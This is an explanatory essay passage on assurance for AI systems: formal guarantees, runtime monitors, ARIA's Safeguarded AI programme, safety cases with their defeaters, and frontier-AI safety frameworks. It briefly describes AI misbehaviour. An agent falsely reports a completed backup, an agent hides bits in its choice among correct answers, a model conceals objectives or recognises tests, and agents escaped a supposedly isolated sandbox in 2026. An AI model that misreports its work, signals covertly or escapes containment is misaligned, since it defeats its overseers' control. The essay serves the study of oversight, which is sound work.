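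The room stays below 50 degrees for as long as the model's assumptions hold, and nobody has to predict the temperature more than two minutes ahead. This is a strong reply to the objection about time, but it only works if the fallback controller can always reach a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous. The fallback controller has to bring the car safely to a stop, and proving that it can requires a separate model of the road, ideally one with weaker assumptions.

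A runtime monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold while the system runs. If the room warms by 2.5 degrees in a minute, the monitor detects that the 2-degree limit is wrong and triggers the fallback controller. That may be too late, because a room just below 46 degrees would reach almost 48.5 before the monitor detected the error, and almost 51 before the cooling took effect. If the program handed over control at 45 degrees instead, the room would stay below 50. The extra degree is a safety factor, and the engineers have to choose it without knowing exactly how wrong their model might be. The extra degree wouldn't help with a battery that adds 10 degrees in a minute, because the room would already be too hot by the time the monitor detected the problem.

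Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair reply to people who advertise guarantees without mentioning their assumptions. But the kind of guarantee in Ammann's response is conditional, and a monitor is useful because it can detect when some of the conditions no longer hold.

The monitor and the fallback controller are also part of the trusted base. Calibration supports the claim that the thermometer is accurate, and maintenance records support the claim that the pumps will start. The monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the problems researchers still have to solve.

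### A valid proof of the wrong property

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to decide what to prove. The third claim about the coding agent was that it does no harm. Suppose its owner replaces "harm" with something more precise:

> After every task, the contents of every file that existed before the task still exist somewhere on the disk.

Suppose an engineer proves that an agent can't violate a specified property. The agent's owner then asks it to tidy her folder, and it moves 40,000 files into one directory and renames each one with a random number. She can't find her thesis, which is due in the morning. The proof is valid, but the engineer specified the wrong property, because it allowed this outcome.

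Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measurable substitutes for harm may match people's intuitions in normal situations but fail when an AI system optimises for them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans for tidying files keeps every file but makes them impossible to find. Someone who picks a plan at random will probably avoid these bad plans, but an AI system that compares 10,000 plans will consider about ten of them. If the bad plans are also the fastest and the system selects for speed, it will choose one of them.

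A more sophisticated specification might define harm as leaving the owner worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Suppose she asks the agent to back up her thesis, and it reports success without copying anything. If it had done nothing, she would have had no backup either, so by this definition the agent seems to have done no harm. But she believed the report and wiped her old laptop. The specification should have compared the outcome with one in which she knew she had no backup, but the verifier has no way to determine that this is the right comparison.

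Learning the specification from people's choices may not solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, can't determine exactly what people want. For example, someone who never opens an old folder may consider it worthless or may be keeping it for a tax inspection.

Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list conditions that the system must avoid, and AI tools can search for surprising cases that it allows. She says other approaches to AI safety have similar gaps between what people write and what they mean, and a formal specification can at least be inspected. For the coding agent, her most useful idea is to require only that the system can recover. The agent's owner could require that every state of her folder stay restorable for 30 days. A verified storage system could enforce that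 without anyone defining "needed", and it would have rescued the thesis. It wouldn't help if the owner noticed a loss on day 31, and restoring the folder wouldn't undo the harm from a published password or the faulty drug-dose program.

An AI system might also hide information in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 programs all meet a specification, choosing one can convey 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the system could only give that answer or decline. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most programming tasks have an enormous number of acceptable solutions. She also suggests a weaker version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

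### Three specifications for a DNA machine

The dispute about machines that make DNA shows how much a guarantee depends on its specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that such machines should prove their products safe for humans. He said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

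Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's response, that they weren't proposing this. A biosafety board, for example, could draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was understandable, because the 2023 paper describes AI that releases only designs "provably safe for humans". The list is much more practical, but the claim that the allowed sequences are safe then rests on the board's expertise, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a harmless new sequence.

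Ammann proposes something in between. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists would check whether any of its proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would mean 30,000 comparisons, far less work than simulating a human body. She acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. The guarantee would cover only infection by viruses, so a sequence for a toxin might pass.

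### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on these ideas since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", set out the original plan, and ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

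The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised systems to use its tools and would instead make the tools more powerful. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the specialised systems.

In May 2026 Ammann, who had become the programme's director, published a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Under it, the programme moves £18 million, nearly a third of its original £59 million, from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and later ones may include power grids, transport and medical devices.

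Neither reason for the change implies that guarantees don't work. But giving up on consensus seriously weakens the original vision, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from AI systems that people run without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on a global standard for hardware. Hatfield-Dodds had also warned that a simple loop of code is enough to turn an AI tool into an agent that acts by itself, so releasing AI only as a tool wouldn't stop people from turning it into an agent.

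Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because much of a program's environment is other software and hardware that engineers have already described precisely. Matching a model to the world is also easiest there, so success would be weak evidence that guarantees would hold in hospitals or supply chains.

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She leaves open how far people can rely on AI in this work, since that depends on how trustworthy future AI systems are.

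### What cheap proofs change

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The machine-written proofs about Signal and other software libraries in 2026 partly meet that request, and they support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over such work. But they don't show that anyone can build a sound model of a hospital. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification, and the 2026 projects don't refute that view.

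Proofs that can be produced quickly weaken the objection about short time horizons. A guarantee that lasts only an hour could be valuable if the next one takes a minute to prove rather than a month.

Proofs can also help when the model is uncertain, because engineers can repeat a proof under different assumptions to find out how wrong the model could be before the guarantee fails. In the battery room, handing over control at 46 degrees is safe if the room warms by at most 2 degrees a minute. Handing over at 45 degrees allows for 2.5 degrees a minute, and at 44 it allows for 3, which is the most that the cooling can remove. The engineers then know that the warming rate matters and how accurately they need to measure it.

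But to find out whether the room can warm faster than that, someone still has to make a battery fail and measure the heat.

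## The place of judgement in safety cases

Even with measurements from a burning battery, somebody would still have to weigh them with the other evidence about the cooling system, such as proofs, test results and maintenance records, and decide whether it all justifies switching the system on. Engineers in several industries do this by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

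*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator must explain why its own platform is safe, which a general rulebook can't do.

### A safety case for the coding agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Claims can also support other claims, so the case usually has a tree structure.

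Suppose the coding agent's owner wants to use it in her folder for three months and expects to give it 2,000 tasks. She has the virtual machine that seL4 keeps apart from her other files, a storage system that keeps everything restorable for 30 days, and 3,000 test tasks without a needed file being lost. Her safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No file outside the folder changes | Proof about the virtual machine; checks of its settings and memory chips | Deductive, if somebody judges the checks good enough |
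| 2. The agent deletes a needed file in at most 1 task in 1,000 | The 3,000 clean test tasks | Deductive calculation, plus a judgement that her tasks resemble the tests |
| 3. She can restore any file for 30 days | Proof about the storage system; a practice restore | Deductive, if somebody judges that the disk is reliable |
| 4. She notices nine in ten wrong deletions within 30 days | Her past experience | Judgement |
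| 5. On average, at most 0.2 tasks cause a permanent loss | Claims 2, 3 and 4 | Deductive: 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 6. The agent can do no other serious harm | A list of hazards that she and a colleague wrote | Judgement |
| 7. The agent is safe enough for this use | Claims 1, 5 and 6 | Judgement |

The arithmetic in claim 5 is exact, but the result depends heavily on her guess in claim 4. If she notices only half the deletions in time, the figure rises from 0.2 to 1.

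Claim 7 needs a different sort of judgement. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent would lose a file, she would still have to decide whether the time it saves is worth that risk. The answer depends partly on whether the folder contains holiday photos or evidence for a trial.

### Making every step deductive

In most assurance cases, some steps are inductive, meaning the lower claims strongly support the higher one but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step in a finished case to be deductive if possible. When a step has a gap, they recommend adding a "side condition" that closes it, then finding evidence for that condition.

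Claim 6 is a side condition. Without it, the owner would infer "the agent is safe enough" from "no outside files change and few inside files disappear", and a reader might not notice that she had considered only files. She could also add the premise "an average of 0.2 permanent losses is acceptable", which would make the step to claim 7 deductive. This wouldn't make claim 7 more certain, but it would show a critic what to dispute.

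Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that when the people writing a safety case can't yet support a side condition, their software should insert one meaning "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported. This is a good way to stop people from forgetting a gap.

Other writers think assurance arguments are defeasible by nature, meaning that new information can stop even a good argument from supporting its conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the best-known account of such arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, a man was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens. Toulmin treated "presumably" and "unless" as proper parts of the argument. A safety case might similarly argue that the agent passed its tests, so presumably it rarely deletes needed files, unless it can tell when it is being tested.

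The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A deductive version of the argument would include the premise "the agent can't recognise a test", and the discovery that defeats Toulmin's version would also show that this premise is false. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their premises are plausible rather than certain. They prefer deduction mainly because it leaves doubts "nowhere to hide".

That is a good reason when somebody can list the exceptions. When nobody can, the deductive version needs a premise such as "no other exception applies", which is hard to support. It is more honest to leave the list open with Toulmin's "unless", as Aristotle did when he relied on a judge to handle cases the lawgiver hadn't foreseen. The deductive version is probably better for finding gaps, but readers may easily take a valid argument as proof of its conclusion.

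Plausible premises don't always lead to a plausible conclusion, although Bloomfield and Rushby also say that they do. If a case has 20 independent premises, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only 36 percent. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore considers probability as well as logical soundness. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. It uses a reasoning engine to analyse assurance cases, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

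### Weighing evidence and doubt

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely when the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with a measure from the philosophy of science. If e is the evidence and c is the claim, its weight is

> [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] / [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a good agent deletes a needed file in 1 task in 2,000 and a bad one does so in 1 task in 500. The good agent has a 95 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without such a deletion and the bad one has an 82 percent chance, so 100 tasks without a deletion have a weight of only 0.07 as evidence that an agent is good. For 3,000 tasks, the chances are 22 percent and 0.2 percent, which gives a weight of 0.98.

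Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough estimates such as "low" and "high" to numbers. In one of their examples, engineers have checked a tool for judging test results, but only against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Unless the engineers know how the change affects the tool, the check is not evidence that the tool works for the new requirements. The owner of the coding agent has the same problem if her 3,000 tests used last month's model.

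Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be "indefeasible". Its authors must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. They can accept small residual doubts, but only if they examine them and consciously decide to do so. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby says that, realistically, a case meets this standard when one cannot imagine any new information that would make one revise the conclusion. He says this tests whether a belief is justified, and that guaranteeing its truth would require omniscience.

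Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, but it depends on how much people can imagine. The designers of the early-warning system at Thule might honestly have believed their case was indefeasible until the system's radar picked up the Moon.

### How people look for defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which could all affect the owner's claim about deletions:

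- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the agent's log shows that it deleted 12 needed files last week.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a bug in the script that counted deletions.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, such as applying results from tests with a fresh folder to one that the agent has been changing for weeks.

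One way to look for defeaters is to ask, for each step, how its conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing a countercase, a case for the opposite conclusion. The owner's colleague might argue that the agent is dangerous because the owner publishes its code without reading it, so a clinic could use a program that calculates the wrong drug doses. If the colleague is right, Claim 6 is false even though every proof and test result in the case is correct.

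According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team should then gather evidence to refute or sustain the defeater. If they sustain it, they have to change the system or the argument. The owner could have an expert review any code before she publishes it, or she could limit the case to code that never leaves her computer. The case isn't complete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

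Some researchers measure confidence by counting the doubts a team has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that the team identified 20 doubts, called defeaters, and resolved 18. The score isn't a probability, and the notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team that thinks of only five defeaters and resolves them all gets 5|5, which looks better than 18|20 but may reflect a much worse search.

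Language models may make it easier to search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines how well they identify them in two case studies. A model could suggest hundreds of defeaters in a few minutes, but people would then have to decide which were credible, and even a long list wouldn't establish that none were missing.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In a 2011 paper criticising safety cases, Nancy Leveson argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should start by trying to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

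Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept this concern as valid because people have to judge the evidence, the assumptions and the reasoning steps. Outside reviewers help, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that these reviewers typically take part only occasionally, mostly near the end. Their solution is to search for defeaters at every step.

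This moves Assurance 2.0 much closer to what Leveson wanted. But a team that wants its product approved can still choose defeaters that are easy to rebut and dismiss them too quickly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater, though a biased author may assess it poorly.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly judgement in safety cases can go wrong. In September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger the aircraft had carried for decades.

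BAE Systems finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the crash, working with the Ministry of Defence and with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The case also described fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet had dozens a year.

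The rules of Assurance 2.0 would have exposed some of this. An open hazard is an unresolved doubt, so nobody could have called the case complete. But the rules wouldn't automatically have caught the false statement about leaks. A deductive argument can be valid even if a premise is false, so somebody would have had to check the maintenance records.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with the people who operate the equipment writing more of them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors wouldn't start by assuming the system was safe.

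Leveson also complained that there was little careful evidence that safety cases make anything safer. This complaint is harder to answer. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases, but it changed the regulator and many safety practices at about the same time.

Disasters are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose an industry would have one every 20 years on average without safety cases and one every 40 years with them. Its chance of going 20 years with no disaster would be 37 percent without safety cases and 61 percent with them, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that they work. Researchers could learn more from smaller accidents, or by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many reviewers find. Until there is better evidence, the argument for safety cases rests mostly on the plausible idea that writing down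 one's reasoning makes mistakes easier to find.

### How much risk the law accepts

British law requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, Lord Justice Asquith explained that this involves comparing the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer in court has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

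Suppose a £50,000 machine guard lasts 20 years and reduces each worker's annual risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With ten workers, it prevents an average of 0.018 deaths over that time. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £36,000.

The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost is only 1.4 times the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so the employer should probably install it. With a single worker, the cost is about 14 times the benefit, and the employer has a good argument for leaving the guard out. With three workers, the ratio is nearly five. The Act doesn't specify whether that is grossly disproportionate, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for deciding.

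The European Commission took Britain to court over the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", arguing for a stricter duty on employers, and lost in 2007. The EU's own AI Act also relies on judgement. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number. The company that provides the system makes this judgement first, because it has to run the risk management process.

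A single numerical limit on acceptable risk would be hard to choose, because the Act covers systems as different as exam marking and the control of critical infrastructure. But without one, providers have considerable freedom to accept risks that other people will bear. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also leaves the limit open, since it uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

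The risk that remains is different from the residual doubts in Assurance 2.0. More evidence can reduce doubt, but a carpenter who has no doubt about how often a saw injures people still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Lee and colleagues explain why AI developers can't simply copy safety cases from aviation. Engineers design an aircraft to a detailed specification, while developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Developers' safety arguments therefore rely more on induction from tests and on comparisons, such as a claim that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. The customer may also have no control over a supplier's updates to the model. If the coding agent's model were updated this way, the owner would lose her evidence for claim 2, but the proofs behind claims 1 and 3 would still hold because they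 don't depend on the model.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed to a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer claims that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. This kind of argument has the advantage that tests can quickly refute it, but it stops working once models become good at hacking.

In 2025 institute researchers helped sketch two kinds of argument for more capable models. In one, a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that it won't smuggle out sensitive data. Testers build versions of the model that try to do this, and the company measures how well its safeguards stop them. The case depends on the testers getting the model to attempt this as skilfully as it can, and on the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the tests.

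The other argument is about a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. It has four main claims: the model has become good at the debating game, this skill makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and the situation can tolerate some mistakes. The researchers presented this as a sketch with open problems, and qualifiers such as "mostly" and "some" leave it far from an exact guarantee.

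Developers' published policies were less detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed those of 12 companies and found that assurance processes were the weakest part of their risk management. OpenAI scored highest with 30 percent, while nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that these processes depend on assumptions, and it didn't list them for specific processes. Outsiders can't easily criticise a safety case that leaves out its assumptions, because they don't know which facts would undermine it.

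On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

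In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how a safety case would be reviewed. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If somebody finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

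The dissent is a sensible defence against the bias that worried Leveson, especially because it comes before training starts. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the model.

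The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also worries about relying on a list of the remaining risks, and the owner's claim 6 has the same weakness.

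One assumption behind such safety cases had already failed in July 2026, when AI agents under test left an environment that people believed was isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. By then OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it also described monitoring and other layers of protection in case one layer fails. In safety-case terms, OpenAI had accepted a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the safety argument, and changed the system in response.

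OpenAI's leaders later proposed making part of this a common standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how to enforce this and what role governments would have, so it is unclear who would decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

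### Claims that outsiders can't check

An independent reviewer may not be able to get the evidence needed for that decision. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, four of them only for comparison. They argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly test what a model does, and Seth and Sankarapu think such tests can't establish these claims.

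For each instrument, they compare the access to a model that its evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap". Each of the seven instruments they discuss most closely includes some claims that evaluators didn't have enough access to check. Singapore's testing framework had the smallest gap, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test, and California's SB-53 had the largest.

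These ratings partly reflect the authors' judgement, as they acknowledge. A company may also be able to comply with a law by supplying documents and vouching for itself. The paper is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check certain safety claims than that the law requires proof of them.

Its central argument about testing is strong. If a model that hides an objective during tests always passes, as a model without one does, then a pass has a weight of evidence of 0. Even if the model with the hidden objective fails a tenth of evaluations, one pass has a weight of only 0.05. Behavioural tests are still useful for claims about other things, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently.

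Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the inside of a model too. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In experiments they cite, these probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. At the 95 percent rate, an answer that a probe doesn't flag has a weight of 0.90 as evidence of honesty.

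That would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from kinds of deception the researchers already knew about. A new model might deceive in a way the probe doesn't recognise, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods can't yet close the gap by themselves. Independent evaluators usually can't use these methods either, because developers let them test a model's answers but don't give them access to its internal activity.
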